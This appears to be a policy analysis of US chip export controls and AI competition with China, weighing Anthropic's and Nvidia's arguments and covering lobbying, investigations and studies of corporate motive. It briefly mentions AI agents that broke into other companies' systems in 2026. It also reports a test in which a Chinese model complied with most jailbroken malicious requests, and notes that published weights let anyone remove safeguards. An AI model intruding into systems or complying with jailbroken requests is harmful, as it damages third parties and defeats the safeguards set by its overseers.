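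If a company with few chips can get close to the leaders by learning from their models, compute matters more for being first than for being nearly as good a few months later. Chinese developers have also found ways to get more out of limited compute. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models about three to four times its size. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that scarcity encouraged many such innovations, though Hugging Face hosts open models and so has its own reason to praise such models. Anthropic replies that developers need chips to discover better methods. This fits with DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which excluded earlier research and experiments.

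Much of what an army wants from AI may not require the best model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and the chips Huawei makes in 2026 should have more than 400 times as much computing power in total. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Export controls cannot take away AI of that standard and could only delay the Chinese military's access to something better.

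### Whether controls have slowed China

Nobody can observe what Chinese AI would look like without export controls, so the most useful evidence comes from companies that have just lost access to chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access threatens Chinese developers' use of overseas data centres. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

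If each new model still brought the same improvement, this would halve Moonshot's rate of progress. If it started six months behind the American leaders, it would be 12 months behind after one year and 18 months behind after two. Anthropic's prediction of a 12- to 24-month lead by 2028 is therefore consistent with what Moonshot reportedly expects. But the new rule may not cut Moonshot off completely, and the company might find other ways to improve.

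Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is already late. One source blamed this partly on American developers' better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could delay the model into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the distillation defences and the chip rule together. It will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown comes from the rule.

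Before November, the controls failed to keep many restricted chips from Chinese companies. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. Huang now says that no company can stop smuggling alone.

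Anthropic uses these leaks to explain how Chinese developers have stayed close despite four years of controls. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to disprove, because Anthropic can treat a Chinese lag as evidence that the controls work and Chinese progress as a reason to tighten them. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported on China's advances in July, and either side could have cited them. The November rule allows a fairer test because it closes a large legal gap. If the government enforces it and the best Chinese models are still only six months behind at the end of 2027, Anthropic's third premise will look doubtful.

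The evidence is stronger for the controls on memory and chip-making machines. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei even more. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China made for it, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

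The American limits on H200s have mattered much less. From December 2025 to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If they were all as powerful as the H200, they would provide about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". Beijing refused to let H200s in, so for much of 2026 the Chinese government did more than the American government to keep them out of China.

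### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Chinese developers seem to want American chips. Epoch AI expects them to keep training on Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Companies asked for permission to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the risks smugglers take are further evidence of demand.

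The Chinese government has other priorities. After Washington allowed sales of the weaker H20 in 2025, Beijing opened a security investigation that amounted to an import ban, according to the South China Morning Post. When Washington later allowed the H200, Beijing kept its market closed to that chip too. McGuire had called the refusal of the H20 a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That is harder to believe now that Beijing has turned down the better H200, unless it is holding out for Nvidia's best.

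In April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it was moving to Huawei's chips, six days after Huang had called such a move "a horrible outcome" for the United States. Washington had been approving licences for Nvidia and AMD chips since December 2025, so an American ban was not the immediate cause. The switch may also be incomplete. According to Anthropic, US officials and news reports say DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that it could not legally buy.

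Nvidia's position in China has collapsed. In May, Huang said the company had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, Forkast reports. Analysts expect Nvidia's share to settle at about 8% or less, down from 66%, according to *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a Dossier newsletter that blames American export controls. The controls caused some of this loss by keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China from 2022, but the fall continued after Washington offered to let some of them back in.

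China was also trying to replace foreign chips years before the controls began, through its Made in China 2025 plan and a national chip investment fund. Hugging Face finds that Chinese chip development has sped up as American controls have tightened, but this is only a correlation, and Washington may have tightened the controls because Chinese chips were improving. The controls probably gave China more reason to do what it already wanted to do. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the November rule will add to that incentive.

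### Whether bans pay for a stronger Huawei

Huawei reportedly expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Huawei also reports more than four million developers on its chip software, up from almost none three years ago. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes how customers and developers who get used to local products could become locked into them.

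But Huawei's main problem is that it needs memory and machines it can't legally buy at any price. Epoch AI expects China's own memory production to grow quickly, cutting Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output would therefore stay at about 1% of Nvidia's.

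H200 sales would also probably take little revenue from Huawei while chips are scarce. McGuire finds that China cannot make enough of Huawei's chips to meet its own demand. A Chinese company that bought 100,000 H200s would probably still want every Huawei chip it could get, so Huawei would lose few sales and China would have 100,000 more chips. The argument that H200 sales deprive Huawei of revenue holds only once Huawei has chips left over.

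That might happen sooner than Epoch AI's figures suggest. Forkast cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that by 2028 China will produce more AI chips than it needs. That is hard to reconcile with the shortages that Chinese developers report. Perhaps Bernstein expects developers to want fewer chips than they would buy in a free market. If Bernstein is right, Nvidia and Huawei would compete for the same orders, and Huang's argument would be much stronger.

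Even if China came to depend on American chips, selling them might give the United States little influence. A buyer can use a chip for years, whatever the seller does. Washington could threaten only to stop future sales, which would mean imposing the ban that Huang opposes. Renting out chips gives much more control, because the owner can switch off access the same day. Nvidia earns money when it sells a chip, wherever the chip goes, but someone who wanted China to depend on American chips to strengthen US security should prefer renting to selling.

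The choice between the two policies depends heavily on how soon AI will change the balance of power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this point in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. If AI transforms armies and economies within two years, delaying China's progress is very valuable. If this takes ten years or more, it matters more that export controls may push China to build a chip industry that future controls cannot affect.

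Ding expects the slower pace. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. Anthropic believes a government could put a new military ability into use within weeks. One of its examples supports a faster pace, at least in cybersecurity. With help from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, though repairing a web browser is easier than reorganising an army.

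### From a company's lead to a safer country

Companies on both sides of this debate could benefit long before anyone knows whether the country is safer. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. The drop is consistent with the security rule also making chips cheaper for American developers, though a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

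A company's lead is also different from its country's. If half of Anthropic's customers moved to Google, Anthropic would suffer, but the United States would lose nothing to China. The same is true if Nvidia loses customers to AMD. An argument that America must stay ahead of China can justify a rule that affects all Chinese developers, but not one that protects an American company from its American competitors.

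Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that "distillation attacks" are illegal. A law against foreign companies that use thousands of fake accounts would fit the security argument. However, American start-ups and universities also train models on other models' answers, and Ding cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's warning that Anthropic's broad language could hurt AI development in the United States. A broad law would protect the leading developers from domestic competition, which is unrelated to China.

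A national lead also does not remove the risk of accidents. Anthropic argues that a close race with China would push companies to release models without proper safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. That seems reasonable, since companies have often cited China when opposing regulation. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be racing one another even if China were two years behind. The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 belonged to American developers. A lead over China would reduce the risk of accidents only if American companies used the extra time to be careful, and they would probably need a common rule to do so.

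Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which AI developers race without knowing each other's progress, and adding competitors makes the race more dangerous when capability is low but less dangerous when it is higher. Ding also expects stricter chip controls to make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, including on agreements that use chips for verification. Anthropic believes that China would be more willing to cooperate if it were far behind. Neither prediction about cooperation has much evidence behind it, because the United States and China have never tried such an agreement.

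Anthropic has better evidence that it matters who builds the leading models. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. If they continue, a 12-month lead would give defenders about that long to prepare before a dangerous ability became freely available.

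Nvidia's profits and national security are most likely to conflict over who buys its chips. The licences approved by May 2026 covered 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are Baidu and BYD, which were also approved to buy chips. Some buyers were added to the list only after they got their licences. If the allegations are right, each sale would have strengthened Nvidia against Huawei and given more computing power to a supplier of the Chinese military.

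Anthropic and Nvidia agree more about access for allies than their quarrel suggests. Anthropic wants the government to promote exports of American AI so that Chinese companies cannot gain "global footholds". This applies Huang's argument about dependence to every country except China. Such exports could help allies by giving them better models and chips than China can offer, but they would also leave allies dependent on decisions in Washington. Under the June 2026 controls, an allied government that relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for its cyber-defence would have lost access for 19 days. Such a government would be safer with a second supplier or its own models, even though American companies would then sell it less.

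## Studies of company texts, interviews and court records

Anthropic and Nvidia could both sincerely believe what they say about China, even if both are wrong. To study companies' motives, researchers have counted words, sorted public comments and interviewed people who work on AI policy. Lawsuits and leaks have also exposed some executives' private messages, which are better evidence of motive than anything written for the public.

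### Counting words about risk

According to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), the *Financial Times* analysed official statements, social media posts and articles published in 2026 by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. For every 1,000 words, Anthropic used five related to risk, regulation or restrictions, while OpenAI used 0.6.

The gap is about eightfold, but it measures what the companies talk about, not which side they take. A company that attacks a regulation also uses the word "regulation". One long essay can also change the result. Suppose a company publishes 100,000 words at OpenAI's rate of 0.6 counted words per 1,000, and its chief executive then adds a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers with a rate of 25 per 1,000. The company's overall rate would rise to 4.7.

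Some technologists blamed Anthropic's warnings for the June 2026 controls on its models. If they are right, the warnings were bad for business, because according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), the valuations of both companies depend on worldwide use of their best models. A company that talked about danger only to advertise its products would have had good reason to stop after June. A second count, covering the months since then, would therefore be more revealing than the first.

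### Safety as a reason not to regulate

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) collects cases in which companies used safety research to argue for voluntary rules. In 2024 Amodei wrote about California's SB 1047 that tests for dangerous abilities were still "nascent", and gave this as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI had used the same word in 2023, when it asked the government to help improve the tests. Yew and Judge object that companies treat the tests as rigorous enough to support their own safety policies but too immature to support a law.

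A test may be good enough for a company that can replace it next month but too crude to write into a statute. That argument against legislating should weaken as the tests improve. Anthropic's position changed accordingly, and by June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing, while OpenAI had moved the other way.

Companies have used arguments for openness in a similar way. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked California to add exceptions for open-source models to SB 1047. The exceptions would have suited Meta's open-weight models.

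Yew and Judge did not count how often companies argue like this, so their examples could be typical or unusual. They also do not claim that the safety tools are ineffective.

### Comments on the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, which let researchers compare companies' answers to the same question at the same time. NITRD, the federal office that published the 10,068 responses, tried to remove proprietary information first, so the published versions may omit some of the commercial reasons companies gave the government.

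For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 responses sent by organisations. Individuals sent about 93% of all responses, mostly about copyright. Frontier developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of AI's risks. These are roughly the priorities one would expect of companies that spend heavily on computing.

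Only 194 recommendations, about 4%, dealt with export controls. Most were for stronger controls or better enforcement. Think tanks gave the subject more attention than other organisations did, so concern about chip exports was not confined to companies that would profit from a ban.

For *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka closely read 45 responses, 16 of them from large technology companies. They found that companies' positions varied with their size, business model and perceived strategic advantage. Meta opposed export controls on open model weights. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud services for classified work, wanted defence and intelligence agencies to use more AI. Anthropic asked for stricter chip controls and for agreements requiring countries with a high risk of smuggling to follow American rules.

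All four companies appealed to national security or to competition with China, and each asked for a policy that suited its business. Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump’s forthcoming AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic framed their proposals in terms of national security. OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages. The White House wanted American dominance in AI, so companies had good reason to use this language whatever their motives.

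Carvão and colleagues call Anthropic's position "protectionist", but they did not estimate whom it would protect or how much the protection would be worth. They also found that large companies and venture capital firms both wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but for different reasons. The researchers thought large companies wanted certainty so they could operate at scale, while venture capitalists wanted to make it easier for start-ups to enter the market. A company's request alone is therefore not enough to establish its motive.

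The study also used a language model to sort all the responses into six "worldviews", such as "accelerationist" and "national security hawk". The researchers told the model to choose "national security hawk" for any response that emphasised American leadership in international competition. The label therefore reflects how a company presented its request, and a company that cared only about sales could easily receive it. In a trial, two models gave matching worldview labels about 85% of the time, but both may have made the same mistakes.

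The 16 companies did not include Nvidia, which had the most to lose from export controls. Carvão is also a former IBM executive, and the study places IBM among the "responsible AI advocates".

### Evidence that businesses give regulators

A company might also influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical material that only its own experts can follow. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

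Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. This counts against the idea that businesses overwhelm regulators with evidence in public comments, though they could still do it in private meetings.

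Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. Companies may leave detailed legal arguments to the groups that represent them, such as ITI in the dispute over the 2026 chip bills. If so, a study of only the companies' own comments would miss some of their arguments.

Tran and colleagues found that businesses had produced 16% of the research works they cited, compared with 40% for universities. These results contradict the paper's discussion section, which suggests that businesses are the most likely to cite their own research. The true figure for businesses may be higher, because they mostly cite websites, whose authors are harder to identify automatically.

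The "business" group also includes companies of every kind, so its average may not describe the few that build leading models. And a citation may have no effect. Tran and colleagues mention a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Themes in the Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages by theme and found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

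Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" and asked them to balance national security against preserving America's lead. Nvidia has a commercial reason to argue that nobody can contain AI. If that is true, export controls reduce its sales without making anyone safer.

Leach argues that the industry shaped how senators understood AI, but senators and academics could have reached the same beliefs without its help. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, in May 2023, before Dally testified at the third. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

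The analysis relies on representative passages and does not count how often each group expressed each belief. It also gives little weight to the strict rules proposed at the same hearings, including Altman's call for a licensing agency.

### Interviews with policy experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They asked what would count as regulatory capture, which companies were influencing policy and how. The table shows the channels the experts mentioned most often.

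| Channel | How it works | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and arguing for particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Winning deference from officials who look up to the industry | 7 |
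| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

These numbers count how many experts mentioned each channel and don't measure how much it changed policy. With only 17 interviews, the difference between 15 and 13 means little. But the result suggests that lobbying expenditure alone is a poor measure of influence, because it would capture little of the agenda-setting that the experts mentioned most.

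Agenda-setting is hard to find in published texts because a company that keeps a subject off the agenda leaves no text about it to count. IFP's finding that frontier developers avoided the evidence of AI's risks might be a sign of agenda-setting, or the developers may only have been writing for an administration that had asked how to remove barriers.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials depend less on companies for information. They also recommend independent funding for AI research, stricter transparency and ethics rules, more access to policymakers for civil society groups, and procedural safeguards. A government could adopt all of these without deciding whether any company's arguments were sincere.

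Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, asked about chip exports more directly. Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, carried out dozens of interviews over three months with companies, academics and officials, including some in Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. The paper divides their views into three strategies:

- **Control:** keep advanced chips and models within a small group of close allies.
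- **Diffusion:** spread American technology abroad as fast as possible, before competitors do.
- **Leverage:** trade access to American technology for security measures or political concessions.

Businesses provided most of the support for diffusion, and Winter-Levy calls some of their opposition to export controls "self-serving". This fits the interests of chip sellers, but fits less well with the prediction that developers with no chips to sell would want strict controls. One explanation is that technology companies short of money, land and electricity hoped to find them abroad. Microsoft complained about the long wait for export licences for its partnership with G42, an Emirati AI company.

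The two sides differed in their expectations of AI as well as their commercial interests. Supporters of control tended to expect dramatic advances soon, while many analysts who favoured diffusion expected AI's effects to take decades. Ding and Anthropic disagree about China for much the same reason. Amodei could therefore support export controls because he expects very powerful AI soon, even if Anthropic had nothing to gain from them.

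Winter-Levy calls the three groups "crude, stylized" and does not say how many interviewees belonged to each. Most interviewees are unnamed, so readers can't check whether people with similar commercial interests gave similar answers.

### What executives wrote in private

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued the company in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its original purpose to pursue profit. The case, *Musk v. OpenAI*, made many of the founders' early emails public.

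The emails show that the founders worried about computing power years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, one of the founders, wrote to Musk that OpenAI had to build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team over the next three years. The founders had also discussed buying Cerebras, a start-up that designs AI chips. Musk doubted that OpenAI could compete with Google on its existing funding. In December 2018 he told the others that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

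OpenAI gave a similar reason publicly in March 2019, when it announced a for-profit company and said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, AI supercomputers and talented staff. The private and public reasons suggest that OpenAI's leaders believed compute was important before they had a large business to protect.

But the founders had other motives. In a 2017 diary entry that later became evidence, Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion. That September, he and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, warned Musk that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control over human-level AI. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive.

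In the January 2018 email, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit to keep it. OpenAI announced the for-profit company 14 months later. In the same passage, Brockman wrote that OpenAI's duty should be to humanity, so although "our biggest tool" sounds cynical, he may have thought the moral high ground was both useful and deserved.

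Another lawsuit, the US government's antitrust case against Google, revealed part of Microsoft's reasoning about OpenAI. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, its co-founder, that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training models. Microsoft had taken about six months to reproduce one of Google's language models because its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted to do the OpenAI deal.

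Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI the following month. In the announcement, Nadella spoke of democratising AI and keeping safety "front and center". The reason given in the private email has much more to do with competition, but the court released the email with long passages blacked out, and those passages may contain other reasons.

Evidence of what Anthropic says privately comes mainly from leaks. In 2023 TechCrunch obtained fundraising documents in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. If Anthropic believed this, delaying its rivals by even a year would have been extremely valuable. But it was asking investors for billions of dollars, so it also had a reason to make early spending sound decisive.

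In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He wrote that the money would probably enrich dictators, but that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He also wrote that Anthropic opposed large training clusters in the Middle East and sales of Nvidia's H20 to China because he thought it was dangerous to let authoritarian governments control the AI supply chain.

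Amodei's private reason for restricting chips therefore matched his public one. Opposing Gulf training clusters may also have meant giving up money and electricity that governments there were offering developers. But he was willing to compromise on whose money Anthropic took, which he justified by the company's need to keep up with competitors. The message was also not very private, since Amodei expected outsiders to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy and may have chosen his words in case it leaked.

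### Who chooses the documents

Lawyers and leakers choose which private messages become public. Musk's lawyers wanted evidence that OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a non-profit. OpenAI had published its own selection of messages in March 2024 to show that Musk had agreed it needed far more money and had wanted to control a for-profit version. When extracts from Brockman's diary became public in January 2026, OpenAI released longer passages and accused Musk of quoting selectively.

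Even genuine documents can give a false impression. If 20 of an executive's 1,000 messages about computing power are cynical, a lawyer who needs ten exhibits can choose only cynical ones. Reporters may be tempted to select in the same way, because a memo that repeats the company's public position is hardly news. Private evidence of sincerity is therefore probably more common in companies' files than in the public record.

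Selective records can also hide selfish motives. Executives who expect a lawsuit may avoid putting their frankest remarks in writing, and companies can ask courts to black out commercially sensitive passages, which are the ones most likely to show what a large stock of chips is worth.

Some companies have also had far more of their messages made public than others. Musk's lawsuit revealed a great deal about OpenAI's founders, while the public has seen much less of Nvidia executives' messages to one another about selling to China. This difference comes mainly from who sued each company, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that OpenAI's leaders were more calculating than Nvidia's.

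The most informative of the OpenAI founders' emails, written from 2015 to 2019, also predate the broad American controls on AI chips. They can show what the founders believed about computing power, but not why the company later took its positions on export controls.

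## Lobbying records, official investigations and proposed checks

American companies have to report their lobbying every quarter, so these records do not depend on a lawsuit or a leak. But they mainly list sums of money and subjects, and contain almost nothing about what a company asked for.

### What lobbying disclosures record

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs lobbyists files a report every three months. The report lists the company's estimated lobbying spending, its lobbyists, the bills and subjects they worked on, and the agencies and chambers of Congress they contacted. The company does not have to name the officials its lobbyists spoke to or state which side it took. If Anthropic and ITI both listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a reader could not tell from their reports that Anthropic wanted it passed and ITI wanted it removed.

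The law also defines lobbying narrowly. A company must list an employee as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying. A chief executive who calls a cabinet secretary every week may never reach that share. The law exempts testimony to Congress, written comments on proposed rules, and contacts with an agency about its own law-enforcement investigations. Some companies instead report under a tax-law definition that covers some advertising and state lobbying, so two companies' totals may not be directly comparable.

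### What the companies spent

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

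*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. These figures add up to about $4.4 million, but POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for the same quarter. The two sources may have counted the reports of outside lobbying firms differently. Both found that spending was rising, which is more reliable than either total.

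The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of the year, Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million, both about the same as in earlier years, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*).

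These totals do not show how much money went to lobbying on chip policy. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, among other subjects, and they do not have to break down their spending by subject.

Companies also lobby through trade associations. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million by the Semiconductor Industry Association to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a summary of the CBS report, puts the association's lobbying in 2025 at $1.8 million, its highest ever, so the $10.5 million probably covers several years or includes other organisations' spending. A former official of the association told CBS that Teter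 had "co-opted" it to oppose stricter controls, but Teter was a longtime board member, and directing a trade association's lobbying is part of a board member's role.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their executives have put far more money into elections than into lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations ahead of the 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors.

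Leading the Future is the largest fund backing lighter regulation, and its main donors include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), funds with such donors want to block state AI rules and defeat the lawmakers who propose them. On the other side, Public First Action supports AI safeguards and export controls on chips. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026.

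The head of one advocacy group told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Most of it does seem to be, but Anthropic's donation is an exception. Anthropic's campaign spending is also consistent with its chip policy, so the donation shows that the company was willing to pay for its position, but not whether it holds that position for commercial reasons.

Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter election-finance laws, concludes that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought". Its examples show that companies gave money and that officials later did things the companies liked, but not what the officials would have done without the money.

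### Why spending does not measure influence

Nvidia spent nearly $5 million on lobbying in 2025 and $1.25 million in the second quarter of 2026, almost exactly the same rate. It got its way on the GAIN AI Act in 2025 but was losing over the 2026 bills to restrict its sales, so its spending cannot explain the different outcomes. The White House's change of position probably explains more.

High spending on lobbying can also be a sign of weakness, because a company that expects to lose has more reason to hire lobbyists than one whose position is safe. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI in the current session, and about half aim to reduce the technology's harms.

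Political scientists have found a similar pattern in other industries. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found little relation between each side's resources and who won. Both sides often had money, and policy usually stayed the same.

Some of the most valuable access to officials adds almost nothing to a company's lobbying total. CBS's sources said that Teter spoke to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. The three companies' combined lobbying spending in the third quarter was less than 0.1% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in those months. A company would hardly notice doubling its lobbying budget, so the size of that budget is a poor measure of how much a policy is worth to it.

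### The Megaspeed inquiry

Commerce Department officials decide which chip exports to license and which foreign companies to blacklist. A company that wants to influence these decisions has to persuade only a few people, mostly in private. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that used Nvidia's chips, has become the main test of whether Nvidia influenced such decisions improperly.

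The government has confirmed the outline of the case. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, published in November by the Department of Justice (2026), it gave an unusual account of an open investigation. 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, sets out the dates:

- In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed had broken export controls.
- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
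- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site and questioned its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The two departments announced no charges and did not say how many chips were involved. Megaspeed denies breaking any law.

The most serious allegation concerns an email in which Teter asked the investigators about the case and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduces much of the *New York Times* report that revealed the email. Investigators often talk to companies, but Kessler was their superior, and some of them feared that his contact with Nvidia had compromised the case.

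Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) dates the email to August 2025. It also reports, citing an unnamed Commerce official, that the investigators declined a meeting and that Kessler told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book". CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports a broader accusation, also from unnamed insiders. The table lists the main allegations and the replies.

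| Allegation | Source | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia used a senior official's name to get information about the case | Unnamed officials | The Commerce Department denied that senior officials told investigators to share information with Nvidia |
| The Commerce investigation stopped because of Nvidia's email | Press reports | The joint statement described the Justice Department's lead as following the site inspection |
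| Lutnick and his deputies obstructed smuggling cases | Unnamed insiders | The joint statement cited 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump |
| The Commerce Department was slow to blacklist Megaspeed | Press reports; Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed it" | The Commerce Department says it has enforced its rules aggressively |
| Nvidia sold chips to front companies for China | Senator Elizabeth Warren | Huang denied selling restricted chips to anyone Nvidia believed was diverting them |

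The *Times* account suggests that the link between the email and the pause is more complicated than cause and effect. Its sources said that officials moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it from any appearance of influence. If so, Nvidia's contact disrupted the investigation but led to a criminal inquiry, which Nvidia is unlikely to have wanted. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) reports that the government disputes that the investigation was disrupted at all.

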